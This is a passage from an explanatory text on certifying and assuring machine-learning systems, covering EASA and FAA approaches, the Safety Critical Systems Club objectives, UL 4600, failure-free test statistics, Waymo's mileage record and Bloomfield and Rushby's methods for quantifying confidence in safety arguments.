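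Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider the project proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. The example was easy because the network was compact, served a low-risk function, and imitated an algorithm that could supply the correct answers. The project is good evidence that the negotiation can work, but much weaker evidence that existing processes could certify a camera system that has to find a runway in rain.

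The FAA also looks for a different kind of evidence. In meetings with industry it described six characteristics of a trained model:

- how closely its output matches the expected output;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

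Applicants would set requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. This is closer to the justification-based approach, because the applicant proposes the numbers for its own system and must defend them. Another company can't look up the required amount of work in a table, although published issue papers for common uses would help.

Manufacturers want a single process that both regulators accept, as they have with DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, has been writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft uses the W-shaped process and draws on AMLAS among other sources. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described it, the committee planned to release it in mid-2026 and to cover only Levels C and D. The committee's members, who include regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for Levels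 A and B.

EASA worried that the draft standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft emphasised the development process over evaluation of the finished model, echoing an old criticism of inferring that software is safe because it was developed carefully. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two regulators do not agree, companies will have to certify each system twice, at a cost that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft.

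### Whether developers can meet the objectives

EASA acknowledges that current technology may fall short of some of its objectives. *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* investigated whether developers could satisfy EASA's requirements for a deliberately simple task. In this task, a neural network imitates the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field.

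The original model supplies the right answer for any position, altitude and date, so the developers have no labelling mistakes and can generate as many examples as their computers allow. The network takes a handful of numbers as input, compared with the millions in a camera image. Even under these very favourable conditions, the researchers found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and "currently very limited theoretical guarantees".

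EASA can fix an ambiguous definition by rewriting it. High cost raises the question of how much expense is reasonable for the confidence gained. ACARP was designed to address that question, which a list of objectives does not settle. The lack of theoretical guarantees is the hardest problem, because better wording and a larger budget may not solve it.

A textbook formula shows why a generalisation bound is so demanding. Suppose a learning process could produce any of *N* different models, and the developers train on *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

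training error + √((ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*)

For a network with one million weights, each stored as one of 256 values, the logarithm of *N* is about 5.5 million. With a million training examples, the second term is about 1.67, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate will be at most 167 percentage points higher than in training. This guarantee is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to one percentage point would take about 28 billion examples. For a network with only 1,000 weights, 100 million examples would lower it to about half a percentage point, and a developer might manage to get that many if a formula can generate them.

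Researchers have found tighter bounds than this one. Developers can also measure a finished model on fresh test data, and by a similar formula, 10,000 independent examples would give its error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Under Objective LM-14, developers should check the bounds from LM-04 in this sort of way. But both calculations assume that the examples come from the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet. If nobody trained or tested the runway detector on snow, neither formula bounds its error rate in snow.

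### How much evidence shows that data are complete

That assumption makes the objectives for data very important. Under DA-03, the developers define the operational design domain, and under DA-04 they write the quality requirements for their own data, such as completeness and representativeness. They then collect data that meet these requirements, and under DM-08 they confirm that the data sets and the domain definition are appropriate. The developers thus write much of the standard they must later meet. Under DA-07 they must validate it, but EASA has not defined what counts as valid.

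Completeness and representativeness can even conflict. Suppose that one landing in 10,000 takes place at dusk on a snow-covered runway. A representative random sample of 20,000 landings would contain about two of these, with a 13% chance of containing none. The sample would reflect normal flying but be almost useless for judging the detector in snow. To obtain 59 such landings, matching the number of foggy images in the sign-detector example, the developers would need around 590,000 random landings. They could search for snowy landings instead, but the data would then overrepresent them, so the overall score would need reweighting.

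One developer might accept two snowy landings, arguing that snow is rare, while another might insist on 59 because missing a runway could be dangerous. Both could write a data requirement, meet it and record the objective as satisfied. An independent checker would catch mislabelled images or missing records, but would have no agreed number for judging whether two landings are enough.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to achieve such objectives. The EASA-supported research project MLEAP studied methods for assessing completeness, representativeness, generalisation and robustness. Such methods can replace a vague word with a measurement, such as the share of weather and lighting combinations that the images cover. Someone still has to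 decide whether 97% coverage is enough and check whether the missing 3% includes conditions such as snow at dusk. Without an agreed threshold, each applicant has to settle this with the authority for its own system, much as Collins did with the FAA.

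## Keeping every objective and justifying the effort spent on each

Under EASA's scheme, as under DO-178C, developers of a less critical system can leave some objectives out. A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club decided that every autonomous system project should instead keep every objective and vary the amount of work on each one with the risk. Practitioners decide how much work to do, but they should also record what else they could have done and why they did not.

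The group expanded its list of objectives in stages. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) covered only the learned component and the software and hardware that run it. They called their objectives necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument. The 2020 edition added the rest of the system. The third edition (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) added guidance on *tailoring* the work to the system's criticality.

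The current edition is V4, from February 2024. According to SCSC, its aim is still to give practical guidance for all industries. Since 2022, the group has removed its comparisons with other guidance and published them separately in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024). It will not update them.

### Objectives at three levels

The 2022 edition has 44 objectives at three levels. The *computation* is the learned component, including its software and computer hardware. The *autonomy architecture* connects that component to the rest of the system, for example through sensor checks and monitors. The *platform* is the whole product, such as a car.

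| Level | Main concern | Objectives | Sample objective | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults | 19 | Protect against harm when inputs in use differ from those in training | A statistical check shows that this winter's images look unlike the training images |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults | 11 | Tolerate failures in the equipment that supplies the component's inputs | If the camera fails its self-test, the car uses its map and slows down |
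| Platform | Deciding what the product should and should not do | 14 | Make only reasonable safety demands on people | A driver who has stopped watching the road gets enough time to take over |

Some problems are visible only at the platform level. The working group gives the example of a vehicle with several kinds of sensor, some of which work badly in fog. The vehicle may drive safely into a fog bank using the sensors that still work, but it no longer has a backup. One more failure could make it unsafe, even though its designers had provided redundancy.

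### The tailoring rule

Existing standards scale the work in two main ways. DO-178C drops objectives at lower levels, while IEC 61508 recommends different techniques at different levels. The Safety Critical Systems Club rejects the first method for its own list of objectives. It says tailoring should change the effort and the amount of evidence for each one, but is "not expected to remove any objectives from consideration".

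A team applies the rule in three steps:

1. It assigns a criticality level to each computation, architecture and platform separately, and justifies those levels and the relationship between them. Existing schemes, such as safety integrity levels, will do.
2. It chooses techniques for each objective to suit that level. Where an objective resembles ordinary engineering, the team can borrow an existing scale. For software that prepares training images, for instance, it could use aviation's levels for qualifying software tools.
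3. Where no such scale exists, it records the techniques that "could plausibly have provided additional confidence" but that it did not use, and gives its reasons. For a highly critical system, those reasons must be "very strong".

An independent reviewer should be able to use this record to judge whether the team has met each objective with enough confidence.

A learned component can have a low criticality level inside a highly critical platform, for example if a very reliable subsystem monitors it. EASA is stricter about using a backup to lower the component's level.

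The working group justifies keeping every objective by how it derived the list and by comparing the list with other guidance. This shows that other experts raise the same topics, but not that a system whose failure would do little harm needs work on all of them. Still, a team can deal with an unimportant objective briefly, and it has to think about an objective at least once to know that it is unimportant.

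### Coverage at "Basic" and "Very High"

The 2022 edition shows example tailoring of the 19 computation objectives at two levels. "Basic" is likely to be the minimum in practically every case, and "Very High" is a plausible maximum. The tables list 24 activities at Basic and 81 at Very High, and every objective has at least one at both levels. By contrast, a DO-178C project at Level D does not have to address 45 of the 71 objectives that apply at Level A. The working group has less confidence in these tables than in the objectives.

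One objective reads "The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage." It has one activity at Basic and eight at Very High.

| Activity | Basic | Very High | Meaning for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the inputs expected in use | Yes | Yes | Signs on British roads in rain, fog, glare and other expected conditions |
| Cover the theoretical range of inputs | No | Yes | Any picture the camera could produce, including scenes that should never occur |
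| Cover inputs caused by failures elsewhere | No | Yes | Pictures from a camera with ice on its lens or a frozen frame |
| Cover inputs from an attacker | No | Yes | Signs with stickers designed to fool the network |
| Cover the algorithm's internal features | No | Yes | A measure of which artificial neurons the test images activate |
| Use mathematical proof | No | Yes | A proof that fog up to a certain density does not change the label |
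| Repeat tests enough times when rewards vary by chance, and when the environment changes (two activities) | No | Yes | Not applicable, because these concern reinforcement learning |

Even the Basic activity is open to interpretation, because it only requires tests to cover the expected inputs "suitably". The working group suggests sorting scenes into categories, such as weather and road type, and measuring how many combinations the tests include. For the sign detector, getting 59 results for each of the 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 images.

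Suppose another team covers only every *pair* of conditions, such as heavy fog with low light. Each image shows one value for each of the six conditions, so it counts towards 15 pairs. A carefully designed set of about 1,000 images could provide 59 results for every pair. Both teams could claim suitable coverage, although the first used a hundred times as many images. The smaller set would leave about 700 or more of the full combinations without any images. If a partly hidden sign is hard to see only when it is also damaged and in fog, the team might never find out.

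The working group also suggests testing with images that should not produce a detection. For this detector, these might include a red octagonal advertisement or a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Such images are easy to collect, and they test whether the detector stays within its limit on false reports, which a set containing only stop signs cannot do.

### Recording what the sign-detector team left out

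Suppose a car has no map of stop signs, so a missed detection could be fatal and the detector is highly critical. The team has tested it on real images covering every pair of conditions, and has a mathematical proof for fog. The table shows an invented record of what the team did not do and how a reviewer might respond.

| Technique not used | Team's reason | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring which neurons the tests activate | The measure is not equivalent to code coverage, and the car's chip does not reveal the values | The first reason is good. The second is weak if the team can run the same network on another computer |
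| Testing signs with stickers on them | Nobody has attacked the company's cars | Rejected. Vandals and advertisers put stickers on signs too, and the test is cheap |
| Testing images from a faulty camera | A self-test switches the detector off when the camera fails | Accepted if the team has shown that the self-test notices ice and frozen frames, and that the car then stops safely |
| Proving that glare does not change the label | No mathematical model of glare is realistic enough | Accepted, but the team should test more real images with glare |
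| Testing every combination of conditions | It would cost too much | Incomplete. The team must list the missing combinations and show that it has tested the most dangerous ones |

Without this record, the reviewer would see a good test score and a proof for fog, and would have to notice unaided that nobody had mentioned stickers. A weak reason is also more embarrassing in writing, so a team may run an easy test rather than explain why it didn't.

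If the same detector only displayed signs on the dashboard for a human driver, the team might place it at Basic. The team could then stop after covering the expected conditions and give much shorter reasons. For the stickers, it might write only that the driver can see the sign. This would be a poor reason if drivers tended to rely on the display, so the team would still need some evidence about how people use it.

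Each omitted technique may indicate an assurance deficit. The Safety Critical Systems Club treats managing these deficits as outside its scope and expects it to follow naturally from proper attention to the objectives, so it offers no rule for deciding when a remaining deficit is small enough. A team could use the record to find deficits and then apply ACARP to decide which ones to reduce.

### A list with more theory than practice behind it

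The authors acknowledge that theory supports their objectives much better than practical experience does. In 2019 nobody had used the objectives in practice. By 2022 people had applied them to a number of projects, but the authors still did not consider them "proven through use". They also listed as a known issue that, for many objectives, it was unclear how best to satisfy them or how to demonstrate that a team had done so.

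After that experience, the group made only small changes to the list. It clarified the objective requiring a team to define acceptably safe behaviour for the platform, then deleted another objective that had become unnecessary. This suggests that teams could work with the list, but it is not evidence that the resulting systems had fewer accidents or that two teams with similar systems would do similar amounts of work.

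Most of the support for the list comes from comparisons with other documents. For example, the group checked its computation objectives against neural network requirements that researchers proposed in 1996 and a 2018 analysis of gaps in ISO 26262. Such checks are a good way to find missing topics, but they can't reveal a danger that every author overlooked. When the Safety Critical Systems Club removed the comparisons from later editions, it explained that it had established confidence in the content. That confidence applies more to the choice of topics than to the amount of work on each.

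The web page of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* describes the 2022 edition as a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice". If HSE gave the objectives that status, a British company would find it harder to argue that it could ignore one of them, even if no law mentioned them.

### How the objectives compare with AMLAS

In 2022, the Safety Critical Systems Club compared its own objectives with the six stages of AMLAS and concluded that the objectives suitably covered the same topics. The comparison was deliberately broad and did not consider the argument that AMLAS requires at each stage. It also used the first version of AMLAS, so it does not cover Paterson and colleagues' 2025 redesign of the deployment stage.

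| | Safety Critical Systems Club objectives | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The learned component, the architecture around it and the whole platform | Mainly the learned component |
| What the objectives describe | Outcomes | Outcomes and activities |
| Form of the safety argument | The team's choice | A pattern for each stage |
| Adjustment for risk | The team varies the effort by criticality level and records omitted techniques | No levels; the team justifies its choices |

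AMLAS and the objectives work fairly well together. A team could use AMLAS to build the safety argument for its detector, and the objectives to check for gaps in the architecture and in the demands on the driver. The University of York recommends the objectives as complementary reading in its SACE guidance for whole systems.

AMLAS can be stricter than the working group's illustrative table for less critical systems. AMLAS requires every team to keep separate verification images, whereas the table calls for an independent data set only at Very High. The table also calls for protection against *data leakage* only at Very High. Data leakage occurs when a model has access to information it should not have, such as test images that were also in its training data. A team at the Basic level could therefore follow the table and get an inflated score without noticing. Checking for duplicate images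 takes little effort, so a reviewer could reasonably ask any team why it had not done so.

An objective stated as an outcome can also leave more room for choice than one stated as an activity. The team in the AMLAS example removed German signs from its images, but the working group suggests that training a British detector on European and worldwide signs might make it more robust. Either choice could satisfy an objective that the data capture the required behaviour. Training a detector each way and comparing the two on British roads would show which works better.

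### UL 4600 and its graded prompts

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also makes omissions visible. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety standards organisation, developed it with the safety company Edge Case Research. The first edition appeared in 2020, and the current third edition dates from March 2023.

The standard requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It does not set a number of test miles or a minimum detection rate. Instead, it has hundreds of *prompts*, which are topics for developers to address in the safety case. Each prompt has one of four grades:

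- *Mandatory*: the developers must address it.
- *Required*: they must address it unless it is inherently inapplicable to their vehicle. A vehicle without machine learning, for example, has no training data to discuss.
- *Highly recommended*: they may leave it out if they record a good reason.
- *Recommended*: they may leave it out without giving a reason.

Under UL 4600, a committee fixes the grade of each prompt in advance, so developers have less freedom than under the working group's tailoring rule, which lets them decide which techniques to use for every objective. But UL 4600 lets them leave out prompts of the lowest grade without mentioning them. Developers mainly have to account for missing topics under UL 4600 and for missing techniques under the tailoring rule. A safety case could address a prompt about bad weather with only 12 foggy images, and an assessor would still have to decide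 whether that was enough.

The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its objectives with an October 2019 draft of UL 4600 and found no significant omissions from its own list. The draft was often more specific, though. For instance, it named animals among the things a vehicle might encounter, while the objectives left users to work out what their environment contained. A team that has tested only in cities might not think of a horse on a country lane, so the specific prompt could prevent a fatal accident. But the more general objectives apply to a much wider range of systems, including ones for medical diagnosis.

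UL 4600 also puts more emphasis on what happens after release. Developers define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show whether the safety case remains valid. For a car with a map of stop signs, one indicator could be how often the detector misses a sign that the map shows. If the safety case assumed one miss in 10,000 signs and the fleet misses one in 1,000, the developers know that something in their argument was wrong. They can then revisit their original decision about how much assurance was enough, although the first people to encounter the problem may already have been at risk.

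*The Open Safety Case Framework*, which grew out of work with the self-driving industry, can also help developers write the case. It offers processes that they can adopt quickly, and is meant to produce transparent safety cases with clear evidence and a monitoring plan. Templates reduce the chance of forgetting a topic, but they also make it easy to copy a reason for an omission, such as "the self-test detects a faulty camera", to a vehicle for which it may not be true.

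### Who decides what is plausible and what is a strong reason

The tailoring rule keeps every objective in the record, so a reviewer can easily see when an entry is empty. Under DO-178C, an objective that does not apply at Level D leaves no trace in a Level D project. When developers build a safety argument from scratch, they can leave out an awkward topic, and the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

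The rule is much less successful at determining how much work is required, because it depends on two undefined terms. The first is "plausible technique". Researchers publish new ways to test neural networks all the time, and no team could list them all. A sensible starting point would be the working group's examples for each objective, plus any technique that a competent reviewer suggests. Without an agreed list, a team that knows fewer techniques has fewer omissions to explain, a weakness that ACARP shares.

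The working group also does not define a "very strong" justification. It does not specify whether cost can be one, or how large the cost would have to be. A team and its reviewer could agree to apply HSE's test of gross disproportion to omitted techniques, but they would still have to agree on how much each technique would help.

The record could also become too long to be useful. If a team listed five omitted techniques for each of the 44 objectives, the reviewer would have to judge 220 justifications. At ten minutes each, that would take about 37 hours, and ten minutes is not long enough to check whether a self-test detects ice. Reviewers would do better to spend most of their time on the omissions that could hide the most dangerous faults.

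Someone independent also has to review the record, with enough authority to delay a release when the justification for an objective's effort is poor. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects its objectives to produce the information an auditor would need, but does not specify who should have access to it. UL 4600 goes further by including requirements for assessing whether developers have conformed to it.

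A regulator or a large customer could remove much of the uncertainty by naming, for one class of system, the techniques that a team must use or explain not using. For sign detectors, the list might include tests with stickers, a faulty camera and real fog. The regulator or customer could also rule out certain excuses, such as a fixed launch date. This would make the approach more prescriptive where people have relevant experience, but a team with an unusual detector could still explain why a technique does not suit it.

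## Measuring whether confidence is high enough

A reviewer who reads a list of omitted techniques still has to judge whether the reasons for omitting them are strong enough. A team might settle disagreements about this by agreeing to stop once its confidence reaches, say, 95%, but whether that would work depends on what the percentage measures.

A stated probability could be the chance that the system fails, such as the sign detector missing a sign, or the chance that the argument about the system is sound, such as the test images resembling the roads. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather.

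Both probabilities affect the risk that people face. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them in one formula, where *P* is the confidence in the argument:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the argument is wrong)

Suppose engineers argue that a system will fail once in a billion hours, and they are 99% confident in the argument. Suppose also that if they are wrong, the system will fail once in 100,000 hours. The overall rate is about 101 failures in a billion hours, roughly a hundred times the rate they claim. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the claimed failure rate would reduce the total by only about half a percent, so these engineers should focus on strengthening the argument.

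### Counting failure-free trials

For the failure rate, there is a standard calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a team needs a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

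(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The answer is therefore roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The first row gives the 59 foggy images that the sign-detector team needed. The team would need 93 images to make the same claim if the detector missed one sign, and 124 if it missed two.

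This test is hard to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly *p* will pass only one time in 20. To have an even chance of passing, a system's failure rate must be about a quarter of what the team claims. A failed test therefore does not prove that a system is unsafe, and even a modest claim may require a much better system.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that the testers recognise every failure. The 95% does not account for the chance that one of these assumptions is wrong, for example because labellers missed some of the signs in the fog.

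### Miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving before releasing their cars.

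The robotaxi operator Waymo has now come close to the smaller of those distances, mostly while carrying passengers. It reports 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in those areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (841 fewer). These counts include crashes that were not the robotaxi's fault.

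If a 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, luck could have affected the percentage, but if the human figure is accurate, the data are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars are involved in far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on these roads.

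The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars matched that rate. Showing that they were ten times safer would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need another 12 years to reach 2.75 billion.

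The mileage also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the record is poor evidence about a country lane in snow. The formula also does not account for software updates. Miles driven with last year's software count towards this year's only if somebody can argue, on other grounds, that the update made nothing worse.

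The greatest drawback of using these miles to decide when to release a system is that Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to collect them. The record can justify keeping the cars there or expanding the service, but the company needed some other basis for sending out the first car without a driver.

### Starting from prior confidence

Aircraft makers also have to approve their first aircraft before it has any record in service. A method called *conservative Bayesian inference* uses their prior confidence in the software to shorten the test. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults. After *n* hours without a failure, they can expect another 10 × *n* hours without one.

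The calculation uses the engineers' prior confidence *θ* that the system is free of such faults, in which case it will never fail in this way. In the other case, the system fails at some unknown rate *r*. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *m* hours without one is

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*r*(*n* + *m*))] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*rn*)]

The method is conservative because the engineers use whichever value of *r* gives the lowest answer, so they do not have to guess it. At a very high rate, the system would probably have failed during the test, and at a very low one it would rarely fail in the next *m* hours, so the worst value lies in between. The table gives the result when *m* is ten times *n*.

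| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Lowest chance of ten more failure-free periods as long as the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

Someone who knew only the system's test record would put the chance at about 9%. Prior confidence therefore makes a large difference. Each result is only slightly higher than the engineers' initial confidence, so nearly all the assurance comes from the work they did before the test.

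Even with this help, a test long enough to cover a billion flight hours would be impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that at first, the manufacturer needs confidence only in the first few aircraft over the first few months. They suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate for this. By the rule of ten, that would support another 100,000 hours, or 20 aircraft flying ten hours a day for 500 days. If nothing goes wrong, the manufacturer can add those hours to the test and extend its confidence to a larger fleet.

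This reasoning depends on a justified prior. Engineers who became confident because the system passed its tests cannot count those tests again as evidence. The reasoning also requires later use to resemble earlier use. For example, thousands of ordinary flights provided little evidence about the rare sequence of failures behind the Boeing 777 incident.

The method suits learned components less well, because nobody can reasonably believe that a sign detector will never miss a sign, whereas a conventional program can be free of a particular fault. The detector's developers could instead start from confidence that the miss rate is below some small figure. They would need evidence for that figure, and even a low miss rate would produce failures as the fleet grew.

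### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

If prior confidence carries so much weight, somebody has to check the argument that supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby designed a method for this called Assurance 2.0. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced it, existing assurance cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

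The method first requires every step in the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. For example, a team that has shown its detector works in rain, fog and clear weather can conclude that it works in all the weather the car will meet only if the car will meet no other kinds. The team must add a *side-claim* that the list is complete, which a reviewer who thinks of snow can challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because a step that only suggests its conclusion leaves a gap that may hide a safety flaw.

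Next, the developers weigh their evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. During the Second World War, for example, American analysts found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselages of returning aircraft and 1.11 on the engines. They had examined only aircraft that came back, so the holes showed where an aircraft could survive being hit, not where it needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes.

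One way to weigh evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A detector that finds 99.9% of foggy signs is about 19 times as likely to get 59 perfect results in fog as one that finds only 95%. Both detectors might do equally well on 59 clear images, so perfect results on those would have almost no weight. Similarly, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first. After many successful tests, another success is unsurprising even if the claim is false, so a different kind of analysis is usually worth more.

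The team and its reviewers then look for *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine a claim or a step if they were true. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, developers claim in a safety case that they could take their AI model offline within a day, and their evidence is a successful drill. A reviewer objects that the company might not follow the procedure under real pressure.

Until somebody investigates this defeater, the claim about the drill counts as unsupported, even if many test results favor it. So does every claim that relies on it, up to the top of the argument. If the doubt proves mistaken, the claim counts as supported again. If the doubt is right, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept as a *residual doubt*.

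Residual doubts have to be small both individually and together. Automatic code checkers, for example, often produce warnings that a person has to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such judgements might be acceptable but a hundred might not, because each one adds to the chance of a mistake.

A team has done enough under Assurance 2.0 when it is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Like ACARP, this stopping rule has no numerical threshold, but it does not include cost. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the rule is very demanding. It also relies on people thinking of the right doubts, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outsiders to look for flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

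### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules for calculating confidence in the claims of a sound argument. Under the *product* rule, the confidence in a claim is the product of the confidences in the smaller claims that support it. If those are 90%, 85% and 80%, the result is 61%. Under the *sum of doubts* rule, the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its supporting claims. In this example, those doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%, so the confidence is at least 55%.

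The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change confidence in another. The sum of doubts does not require independence, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong is never more than the sum of each claim's chance of being wrong.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The claim was that if criminals used the model for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer could detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three smaller claims:

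- monitoring will detect the attack within one day;
- the developer will revise its safety case within five days of that;
- it will switch the model off within one more day.

Each of the three stages has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, and the whole step has another side-claim that no time is lost between the stages, making seven components in total. With illustrative confidence values that included 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product rule gave an overall confidence of about 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

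Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. If all seven components have the same confidence *c*, then under the product rule *c*⁷ = 0.95, so *c* must be 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, the seven components share a total doubt of 5%, so each must have a confidence of 99.29%. Both round to 99.3%. The table extends this calculation to larger arguments.

| Components | Needed in each for 95% overall | Overall if each is at 99.3%, by product | Overall if each is at 99.3%, by sum of doubts |
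|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 70% | 65% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 3% | 0% |

Some components could reach these levels. Raising the statistical confidence about fog from 95% to 99.9% takes 135 test images without an error instead of 59, which is not much extra work. But no amount of testing could make an outsider 99.9% sure that a company would switch off a profitable product within a day.

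The confidence required in each component depends heavily on whether the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues note that the three stages may share a budget, staff and research. If all seven components were certain to succeed or fail together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. The requirement is therefore between 95% and 99.3% for seven components, and between 95% and 99.9% for fifty. A team that does not know how its components are related cannot tell where in the range its own requirement falls.

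The team also needs a source for the starting values. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They used language models in place of the experts and ran the process ten times for each of eight doubts about the cyberattack case. The estimated chance that developers have too little incentive to shut a model down was 67%, for example, and the results for each doubt typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows that the process is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong because all the runs can share the same error.

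Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence is difficult to quantify, though trying to do so could improve a safety case. They left open whether any practical method could achieve the confidence needed when harms could be catastrophic. A reliable number would be especially useful to developers of frontier AI, who have no standard that sets how much assurance work is required.

### Why the rules changed

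Under both rules, deleting a piece of evidence and the claim it supports raises the calculated confidence, because there is one fewer doubt to count. A more thorough argument usually has more claims, so it tends to get a lower score. Bloomfield and Rushby had acknowledged this and advised against taking the absolute values seriously. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the two rules for general use, and their 2025 report replaced them with rules that depend on why an argument has several supporting claims.

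Sometimes the claims give separate evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to give 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. In other arguments, each claim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard, and the combined confidence is an average of the confidence in each claim, weighted by the importance of the part it covers.

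The next table applies several rules to the same three claims, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. For the third row, Bloomfield and Rushby assume 89% confidence in the second claim if the first is true, and 95% confidence in the third if the first two are true.

| How the claims are related | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| Unknown, but all must be true | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
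| All must be true, and each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 85% |
| The doubts they remove overlap completely | 90% |
| They remove doubts about the same thing independently | 99.7% |

If the team had agreed to stop at 95%, it would pass in the last row and fail in all the others, so the decision would depend entirely on how the team described the relationship between its claims. A team under pressure to finish would have a reason to describe its evidence as independent, even if it had tested its camera and map on the same summer drives. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the evidence is diverse enough. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, the 99.5% in their testing example falls to about 89.5%.

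The cyberattack argument still fails under the new rules. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined it and found that each stage depends on the success of the one before, so multiplying is correct.

For claims with more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram in which engineers state how the probability of each item depends on others. In their example, which uses numbers they describe as "plucked from the air", a faulty system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the procedure for judging the results is unreliable. If the engineers first require a specification that is easy to test, that chance falls to 13%. The exact figures mean little, but the comparison suggests that improving the specification may help more than running extra tests. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to be most helpful for such comparisons, including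 deciding what to leave out at a lower assurance level.

### Evidence against calculated confidence

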